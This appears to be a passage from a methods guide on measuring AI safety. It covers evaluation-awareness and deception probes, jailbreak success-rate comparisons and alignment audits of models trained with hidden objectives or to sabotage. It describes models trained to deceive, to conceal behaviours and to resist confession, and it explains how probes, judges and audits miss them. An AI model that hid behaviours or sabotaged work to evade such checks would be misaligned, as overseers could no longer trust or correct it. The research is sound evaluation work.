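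Adding items shrinks the last two terms but not the second. Noël's figures imply that with only one framing, the second term is about 47 times the model variance, so even unlimited items would give a reliability of 1/(1 + 47), or 0.02. Unlimited framings with the same items would give 0.54.

That is still below the conventional 0.8. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but the Qwen2.5 models differed much less after averaging over framings. The 0.8% figure also depends on which models are compared, since four closely related models may have little real difference to detect. Reliability with one framing was low in all three families, ranging from 0.012 to 0.263.

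Technical choices that papers rarely report also affected the results. Noël compared 12 versions of the method that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as how they handled line breaks and which layers they included. In that analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

One objection is that Noël chose the framings to be diverse and then measured that diversity. Noël replies that the published correlations from both earlier studies fall within the range of the 36, so the framings do not go beyond what researchers already use. This is weak support, because the range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and would include almost any correlation. The framings that Noël prints in full for the three examples above are better support, because they are ordinary descriptions of deployment that another researcher could well have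 written. As Noël acknowledges, the size of the framing effect is specific to this set, but the objection gives no reason to trust a result from a single framing.

### Scoring a direction with no content

A direction that contains no information about evaluation can still score well. Manek had built each direction by averaging the differences between the activations for two answers to each of 204 questions. Noël randomly reversed the signs of some of these differences before averaging. This keeps the questions, the model and the choice of best layer, but removes what distinguishes one answer from the other.

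The content-free directions reached 70–116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of the two prompt formats in the released code Noël used. One of the four models beat its control by two standard deviations under one format, and two others did under the other format.

The test set, which comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, is part of the reason an arbitrary direction can score well. Its evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and its deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUC of 0.993, so even an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of the difference. Taking the best of 24–36 layers and counting an AUC of 0.3 as highly as 0.7 raise the score further. A published score should therefore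 be compared with the distribution of scores that randomly drawn, content-free directions get under the same rules.

The same problem affects a more optimistic result. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts from this dataset in ways that disrupted models' answers, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the model's internal representation remained intact, but the probe could instead be using subject matter or vocabulary that the rewriting did not change.

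These findings don't show that models lack evaluation awareness. The increase with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the one correction Noël could apply, with the correlation falling only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the stronger check, with content-free directions, on their results, which would have required running all 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

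### Perfect aliasing

Format and context are hard to separate when they usually occur together. A probe trained on data where two properties always coincide cannot learn which one its label refers to. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

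| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the last two columns are identical, so training a "truth probe" on those trials produces the same probe as training a "prescribed answer" probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs for them must add to one.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth on those trials and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer all along, so the low AUC for the truth alone doesn't show that the model learned to hide the truth from the probe.

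When the probe is trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, the training data includes trials where the two properties differ. This mixed-context probe had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival trials. It was also trained on roughly 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from the extra data. More ally trials alone could not have resolved the ambiguity, though, because the two properties would still have had identical labels.

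Aliasing makes it unclear what a probe responds to, but the probe may still track the truth. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probe had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The mixed-context probe may only be detecting a retained copy of the secret bit, because the prompt states it. In a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed-context probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. That is evidence against simple copying, but no model in that version lied reliably. Mixed-context training also requires labelled lies, which evaluators often don't have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

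Retraining a probe for every condition can similarly make a model seem to have reversed how it represents the truth. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and retrained the ally-only probe for each of 14 wordings. The retrained probes' AUCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained once scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both kinds of probe were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Retraining sometimes works better, though. When Jayabahu applied probes from the stated-bit game to the version with an inferred bit, their AUCs fell as low as 0.282, while retrained ones reached 1.000.

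### The prompts behind a deception probe

A deception probe's performance depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of system prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens (words or parts of words) they averaged over. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

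As in Noël's analysis, these shares depend on which options the study included. The prompt pairs covered many kinds of deception and included seven controls about non-deceptive behaviour, but the study used only three layers, all from the middle and later parts of the network. A wider range of layers or a narrower range of prompts could have given a different split.

The best prompt pair also depends on the kind of deception. With the default prompts, the probe's average AUC over ten datasets was 0.689. The best single alternative pair, selected on separate examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs using the test data. On one part of the honesty benchmark MASK, the probe's AUC with the default prompts was 0.374, which is worse than chance. A pair about lying under pressure raised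 it to 0.697.

Perfect aliasing could produce a result below chance, but Jayabahu's experiments do not show that it caused this one. The examples for these probes are labelled by whether the system prompt contains an instruction to deceive, while the factual statement stays the same. The probe may therefore learn to recognise an instruction to pretend, which would work on some datasets and fail on others.

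### When the threshold is wrong

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the Apollo probe in 2025 and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores each response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all tokens in the harmless responses exceeded. With the correct threshold, the detection rate on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

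The mistake made the threshold too low, which can happen when the harmless responses with high scores are short, even though single tokens usually vary more than averages. Suppose 970 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and 30 have ten tokens each, all scoring about 3. The short responses contain only 0.15% of the tokens, so a threshold based on pooled tokens falls below 1. All 30 short responses exceed it, and the false-positive rate is 3% instead of 1%.

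The mistake doesn't affect the AUC, but it carries over into any corrected score. If 10% of responses are deceptive, a probe with a sensitivity of 0.732 and a true false-positive rate of 1% flags 8.2% of all responses. An evaluator who believes the sensitivity is 0.96 will correct this to 7.6%, which underestimates the rate of deception by about a quarter.

### What interventions on activations add

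The checks so far concern only what a probe can read. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations while the model runs.

One method is ablation, which means removing the probe's direction and measuring whether the model gets worse at its task. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that removing the direction usually leaves the information in the model. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two places and the probe reads the first. Removing the first copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. If the model uses the first copy, its performance drops sharply even though the bit is still there. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the bit doesn't matter.

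Jiang found this pattern in small networks that kept track of simple quantities, such as whether they had seen an odd number of ones. In one network, a probe was 98.7% accurate, and after Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe was 98.8% accurate. Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 directions were gone. On two of the three tasks, removing a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by under 4%.

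This is good evidence that those networks depend on the removed directions. But a model could still encode the information in a form that linear probes can't detect, and the experiment doesn't show where the computation happens. In larger models, Jiang often used up the available removals before the probes' performance fell to chance.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers along an evaluation-awareness direction. The model then labelled every deployment prompt in one test as an evaluation, and its compliance with harmful requests changed. Steering with random vectors had none of these effects. Steering at a single layer did very little in three other models.

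The random vectors show that the effect depends on the direction, but not that the direction represents evaluation. A direction that represented "looks like an exam question" could have much the same effects. Steering along a direction built only from differences in format would be a more informative control.

A direction can also influence a model's behaviour without predicting it well, or the reverse. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a probe's score on a prompt and how clearly the model stated that it was being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19. The models rarely stated it at all, which left little to predict. Steering along the same direction still raised the clarity of these statements by 0.2–1.5 points on a 0–3 scale.

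Jayabahu found the reverse in a Gemma model instructed to deceive. On rival trials where the secret bit was 1, steering along the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. Steering along the mixed-context direction moved it only between 37% and 52%, even though that direction was better for reading the truth. A researcher who chose the "real" truth direction by its effect on behaviour would have picked the worse probe.

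### The order of the checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. List everything that differs between the two sets of training examples, including format, length, topic, source and the answer the task prescribes.
2. Try to predict the labels from the text alone, with word counts and length. If that works, high probe accuracy on the same examples is weak evidence.
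3. Build training examples in which the competing properties come apart. Test the unchanged probe on sources that were absent from training, with both labels represented.
4. Run the matching control. For a trained probe, use random labels that preserve the suspected shortcut. For a difference of means, scramble the labels that define the direction. Choose the best layer in the same way for the probe and its control.
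5. Repeat the measurement with several framings, ideally ten or more for a comparison between models, and report every score.
6. Set the threshold on harmless responses, scored in the same way as the responses in the test. Check the false-positive rate on a separate set that resembles the target.
7. Intervene on the activations last. After an ablation, train a new probe to see whether the information is gone. Compare every intervention with random directions and with a direction for the likeliest confound.

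## Comparing attack success rates from red teaming

A red-team pipeline has more parts than a judge or a probe, and changing any of them can change the attack success rate even if the model stays the same. Most published rates are for jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

| Part of the pipeline | What can differ |
|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Which requests are on the list, and how harmful they really are |
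| Attack procedure | The method, its settings and the attacker's access to the model |
| Number of attempts | How many responses the attacker may collect for each goal |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings |
| Judge | The definition of a harmful response, and the judge's error rates |
| Counting rule | Whether one success is enough for a goal to count |

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. A medical study that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it had. For a jailbreak, the estimand includes the definition of success, the population of goals, what the attacker may do and how results from several attempts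 are combined.

### 392 chances against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an established attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, which gave it 392 chances per goal, and a separate model picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG refined its prompt over 500 steps but then generated only one response.

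If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The reported gap could therefore have arisen even if GCG's prompts were more effective per attempt. To make the comparison fairer, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, using prompts from its intermediate steps.

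The formula applies to a single prompt, and the average over many prompts is not enough to predict what repetition will do. Suppose two models each comply with 1% of harmful requests at the first attempt:

| Success rate after | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| A tenth of goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% |

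Chouldechova and colleagues found a real case of this when they reran the experiment with 49 responses per prompt under each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many prompts less likely to succeed, while moving others from almost no chance to a small one, and 49 attempts are enough to turn many small chances into successes. (On the smaller 7B model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly as well.)

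The same variation between prompts makes it risky to extrapolate success rates to larger numbers of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the success probabilities with a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. A model of this kind fitted badly when *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied it to attacks with 100 attempts, because attacks on some goals succeeded almost every time and attacks on many others never did.

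### Asking again without an attack

Repetition can also make an attack look better than no attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per goal, against a baseline of one attempt per unmodified prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each unmodified prompt 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate reached 0.83. Chu and colleagues had reported 0.31 for the single-attempt baseline, 0.88 for the best jailbreak on this model and less than 0.6 for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues caution that the figures are not directly comparable because they used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses.

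There is reason to take that caveat seriously. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent the same Llama model 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times each, at the software's default temperature of 0.8. In their main test, with one attempt per request, all three of their automatic judges had recorded no successes. After 100 attempts, the share of requests with at least one success depended on who was judging:

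- 100% when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted
- 80% with a classifier released by Huang and colleagues
- 50% with Qwen3 following detailed scoring instructions
- about 42% by one author's informal reading

The 0.83 also comes from the classifier in the second line. The true figure could therefore be much lower, especially since a temperature of 2.0 tends to produce more incoherent text, which Nguyen and colleagues found among the apparent successes even at a temperature of 0.8. Still, by the strictest of these measures, repetition raised the success rate from zero to about two requests in five.

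False positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, 50 failed attempts will produce at least one false success for 39.5% of goals. A specificity of 0.99 per response therefore becomes 0.605 per goal. Real errors are rarely independent, and fewer goals will be affected if the errors are concentrated on a few requests. Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's errors on the whole procedure, including any step that selects the best response.

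### Best, average or any

Counting a goal as achieved after one successful attempt makes sense when an attacker needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this rule with one that requires every attempt to succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. If a prompt works half the time, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of meeting the first rule and a 3% chance of meeting the second.

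Attacks with adjustable settings raise a similar question. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks on 100 goals under many settings:

| Attack and model | Settings | Best setting | Average setting | At least one setting works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
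| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three rates. The rate for the best setting applies to an attacker who already knows which one to use, and the average applies to one who picks at random. The last column describes an attacker who tries every setting, but it also allows up to 36 attempts per goal, and each attempt is another chance for the attack to succeed or for the judge to make a mistake. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from using different settings rather than from repeated attempts.

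### Harmful prompts that break no policy

A success rate also depends on whether the goals are harmful. The 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. When sent unmodified, they succeeded on the first attempt 31–52% of the time, depending on the model, and 80–94% of the time in some categories, such as adult content.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many asked for nothing the policies forbid. One, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also checked all ten prompts in the "Political Activities" category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering two others clearly would not, and the remaining seven were borderline. Many of the ten asked whether the model could do something but didn't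 give the details needed to do it. One prompt asked for help producing campaign posts, and Llama 3's response requested more information and contained no posts.

Chu and colleagues cited a success rate of over 0.80 in this category as evidence that jailbreaks overcome OpenAI's ban on political activities. Even if a perfect judge of compliance had measured the rate, it would not support that conclusion, because complying with most of these prompts is not clearly a violation. Comparisons between categories can also mislead when some categories have more extreme prompts than others. If the prompts about adult content are mild and those about crime are extreme, a higher success rate for adult content doesn't show that the model is more vulnerable there.

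Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took more care over their attack goals in *AI Security Leaderboard*. Their report for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, covers weapons and cyberattacks. Two outside experts rated each of 180 technical requests on whether it was feasible, whether it was harmful beyond any legitimate use, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its substance. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and legitimate knowledge overlap. Another 180 requests stated their harmful purpose more openly and had no expert review. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, the models refused almost all of those about chemistry and explosives, which suggests that the developers' safeguards also treat them as harmful.

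### Equal accuracy, different rates

With good goals and equal numbers of attempts, the judge can still create a difference between two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The error rates below follow from their figures:

| | True rate | Judge's accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate |
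|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable because the judge's mistakes on it are mostly false successes, while its mistakes on system A are mostly missed successes. Real judges can disagree even more. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

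The scoring method can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, ranked first when they scored responses by searching for refusal phrases, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last when they used the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. For one model, they read the 50 responses picked by the selection step and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. But the Qwen3 judge gave a higher success rate than the classifier from Huang and colleagues for an attack based on nested fictional scenes, 37.3% compared with zero.

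### Testing jailbreak judges against human labels

Estimates of these judges' accuracy vary widely between recent tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It was right on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. HarmBench's classifier was right on 88.3% of the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested the same classifier and three other judges on responses from a collection of 6,642 with human labels, and found them little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

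Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its main test also uses equal numbers of real and false successes. Its figures therefore describe accuracy on contested cases, not on everything a model writes. Contested cases still matter a great deal in red teaming, because a pipeline that makes many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring response will often keep a contested one.

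A judge with high accuracy can also report many false successes when real ones are rare. In Mu's second set, 73 of the 330 responses were real successes. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Mu's figures imply that it found about 55 of the 73 real successes and added about 30 false ones. The missed successes offset many of the false ones, so the attack success rate it measured was only about four points too high, at 26% instead of 22%. With another attack, the two kinds of error could easily offset each other less.

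In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples responses to many slightly altered prompts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision (the share of reported successes that are real). This correction ignores real successes that the judge missed. It can also underestimate success on goals with several flagged responses, since the chance that at least one is real is higher than for a single response. Using several judges didn't eliminate the errors, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

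The judge in the FAR.AI report made the opposite error. On 600 labelled responses, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% in biology. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75% of the goals in at least one field, so missed successes can put a jailbreak below that threshold. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of goals would score about 69% and not count as universal. The miss rate for a particular jailbreak may differ, partly because Timm and colleagues balanced most of the labelled sample between judged successes and judged failures.

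They ran the same attacks on the flagship models of July 2026. These are the numbers of universal jailbreaks:

| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations of techniques | Among 500 combinations chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Judge error is unlikely to explain differences this large. But the labelled responses came from earlier versions of Claude, GPT and Grok, and so few attacks succeeded on the Claude and GPT models that the judge's sensitivity on them is practically unknown. The table also shows that the choice of attacks matters a lot, since 6% of the attacks in the random set were universal on Grok, compared with 77% in the expert's set.

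Judges are more accurate when a successful attack leaves a visible trace. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), an attack on an agent counts as successful only if the record of the agent's actions shows a specified effect. Two judges agreed with manual checks in 94% and 98% of cases, in samples split equally between judged successes and judged failures. In every error, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success.

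### Designing a fair comparison

The evaluator first has to either fix the number of attempts per goal or report the success rate at every number of attempts up to some limit. Reporting the whole range is better because which attack has the higher success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Suppose attack A always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, while attack B has an independent 5% chance per attempt on every goal. After one attempt, A has succeeded on 30% of goals and B on about 5%. After ten, A is still at 30%, but B has reached about 40%.

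Nguyen and colleagues found such a reversal on Vicuna 7B. An attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses per goal, while the nested-fiction attack had a success rate of 32% with one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the nested-fiction attack rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Some attacks also call other models or do heavy computation, so attacks that use the same number of responses can still differ in effort. Evaluators should report these model calls and computation separately.

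The comparison also needs a resampling baseline that uses the unmodified requests with the same sampling settings, judge and number of attempts as the attack. If the attack can't beat this baseline, the results are not evidence that its changes to the prompt help.

Reviewers, ideally people who know the field, should check the goals against the written policy before the test. For every prompt, they should ask whether a full answer would violate the policy.

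Finally, people should label a sample of outputs from each combination of target and attack, to check whether the judge's errors differ between them. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did this for four versions of an image-based attack. One person labelled 250 responses, with extra cases near the judge's threshold. Replacing the judge's labels with human ones would have changed the four success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 points, without reversing any of the main comparisons. This is a rough check, with about 60 labels per version, but an overall accuracy figure would not have shown how the errors varied between versions. If the errors differ, the evaluator can correct each success rate using the judge's error rates for that combination, as for any LLM judge.

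The final judge should also be separate from any judge that guides the attack, because revising a prompt until a judge marks it as successful may exploit that judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, in their study, the same Qwen3 model helped construct two of the attacks and scored the results.

### What detailed logs can repair

Some faults can be fixed after the experiment if the researchers kept every prompt and response in order, along with the judge's scores.

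| Fault | Are full logs enough? |
|---|---|
| The judge was poor | Yes, if a better judge or people grade the stored responses |
| One attack had more attempts | Often, by recalculating its rate for fewer attempts |
| The studies used different counting rules | Yes, by counting again |
| Some goals broke no policy | Yes, by removing them for every attack, if enough goals remain |
| There was no resampling baseline | No, the model has to answer the unmodified requests |
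| The sampling settings differed | No |
| The judge guided the attack or stopped it early | No, another judge would have led to different prompts or more attempts |

Reducing the number of attempts is simple when they were independent. If *s* of *n* logged responses to a goal succeeded, the chance that *K* of them, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *s*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

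where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. With two successes in 50 responses, for example, five attempts would have succeeded 19% of the time. The evaluator averages this figure over all goals. For an attack that learns from earlier responses, the order matters, so the evaluator has to cut the log after the first *K* attempts instead. If the attack plans its search around a fixed budget, even that won't show how it would have behaved with a smaller one.

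Published studies rarely include such complete records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers don't clearly define their success rate and that the released code often omits the calculation. They ran their own experiments because the available logs were not detailed enough.

### Red teaming without a rate

Many red teams are looking for unknown flaws rather than trying to measure anything, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism. A single harmful response disproves the claim that a model's safeguards always hold, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. Timm and colleagues similarly argue that any universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks is a reason to improve a model's safeguards, whatever the exact number.

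The response does have to be harmful, so someone competent should read it. The 31 "successful" attacks in which the model only translated the request would have proved nothing. Even a real example can't show which of two models is safer, because a red team may have found a flaw in one simply by spending longer on it.

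## Interpreting an audit that finds nothing

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests might miss, such as a hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. AI companies run these audits before releasing a model, and they rely on the results when an audit finds nothing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded, based partly on the company's pre-release audits, that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible".

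A clean result can mean that the model has no hidden behaviour or that the auditors missed it. The chance of a miss depends on the audit's sensitivity, or detection rate, which is the share of hidden behaviours it finds. Evaluators can measure this rate by planting behaviours in models and then auditing them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early trial in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and asked teams to investigate without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But a trial with one planted objective can't show how often the same teams would find a different one.

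### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some models on chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluators who had observed it.

The researchers then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One method used only examples of replies that revealed nothing, while the other also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The collection has one model for every combination, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

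The audit tests for behaviour, and every model showed its behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama did, so it matters less here whether the models hold the beliefs that a lie detector would test for. The researchers also checked for side effects and found that a fault in the training data made some models write the user's next message after their own. Such accidents can distort a detection rate, so the researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

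The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then gave up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A second model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes 896 runs per set. These are some of the results:

| Tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
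|---|---|
| Chat only (the default) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues a reply whose opening words the agent has chosen. The helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

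The best tool, text completion with a helper, averaged 58.0%, but its success rate varied widely between groups of models. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the first kind of confession training and 82.6% after the second. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on models trained on transcripts must be about 31%. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, the models trained on transcripts with the second kind of confession training.

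Completing raw text resembles training on documents, so the high figures may partly reflect a match between the tool and the method used to plant the behaviour. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden behaviour would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on many kinds of models with planted behaviours.

The detection rate also depends on how the auditor uses its tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Another tool lists the concepts that seem active inside the target. On a model that cheats at programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, this tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions. The list of tools in an audit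 report is therefore poor evidence of how much the audit would find. A stronger agent or a human auditor might do better than Haiku, but each would need its own measured detection rate.

### From a detection rate to a probability

To interpret a clean result, an evaluator also needs a prior, the probability of a hidden behaviour before the audit. If the prior is π, the detection rate is *d* and the audit never raises a false alarm, then

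probability after a clean audit = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour. An audit with a detection rate of 35.5% misses 64.5 of them on average and correctly clears the other 900. Of the 964.5 clean results, 6.7% are wrong.

| Detection rate | Where the figure comes from | After a clean audit, prior 10% | After a clean audit, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
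| 0.222 | Hardest group, average over tools | 8.0% | 44% |
| 0.355 | Chat only, all models | 6.7% | 39% |
| 0.580 | Best tool, all models | 4.5% | 30% |
| 0.866 | Best tool, easiest group | 1.5% | 12% |

A clean audit by the default agent therefore changes little. A clean audit by the best tool would be much more reassuring, but only if the model under study belongs with the easiest group. If it resembles the models trained on transcripts, the detection rate is about 0.31 and the probability that the audit missed something is 7.1%, nearly five times the evaluator's estimate.

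The prior probability that the model has the problem matters as much as the audit's detection rate. The audit can't establish that prior, so two evaluators who agree on every detail of the audit can reasonably disagree about what its clean result implies.

### Ten guesses are not a verdict

The calculation assumes no false alarms, but Sheshadri and colleagues report no audits of unmodified models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Their design couldn't have produced a result of "nothing found" anyway, because the agent was told that someone had planted a behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. Given an unmodified model and the same instructions, the agent would probably still list suspicions.

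In a real audit nobody knows the answer, so someone has to check the guesses. Suppose the checker confirms every correct guess but also 5% of incorrect ones. These errors add up over repeated guesses, as a judge's do over repeated attacks. If the audit makes ten incorrect guesses, the chance that the checker rejects all of them is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which is the audit's specificity.

For a model with a hidden behaviour, the audit comes back clean if the agent misses the behaviour and the checker rejects all ten guesses. That happens 0.645 × 0.60 = 39% of the time, so 61% of these models cause an alarm. Many of those alarms are about the wrong thing. An evaluator who took 0.61 as the detection rate and ignored false alarms would calculate a remaining probability of 4.1% after a clean result. With false alarms included, the formula becomes

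probability after a clean audit = π(1 − *Se*) / [π(1 − *Se*) + (1 − π) × *Sp*]

which gives 6.7% again. The false alarms have added nothing to the value of a clean result. They have also made an alarm nearly worthless, since it raises the probability only from 10% to about 15%.

### A company's own audit, with harmless controls

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless controls without this training. An automated agent then ran a lightweight version of the company's pre-release audit on all five. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

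The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained other misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

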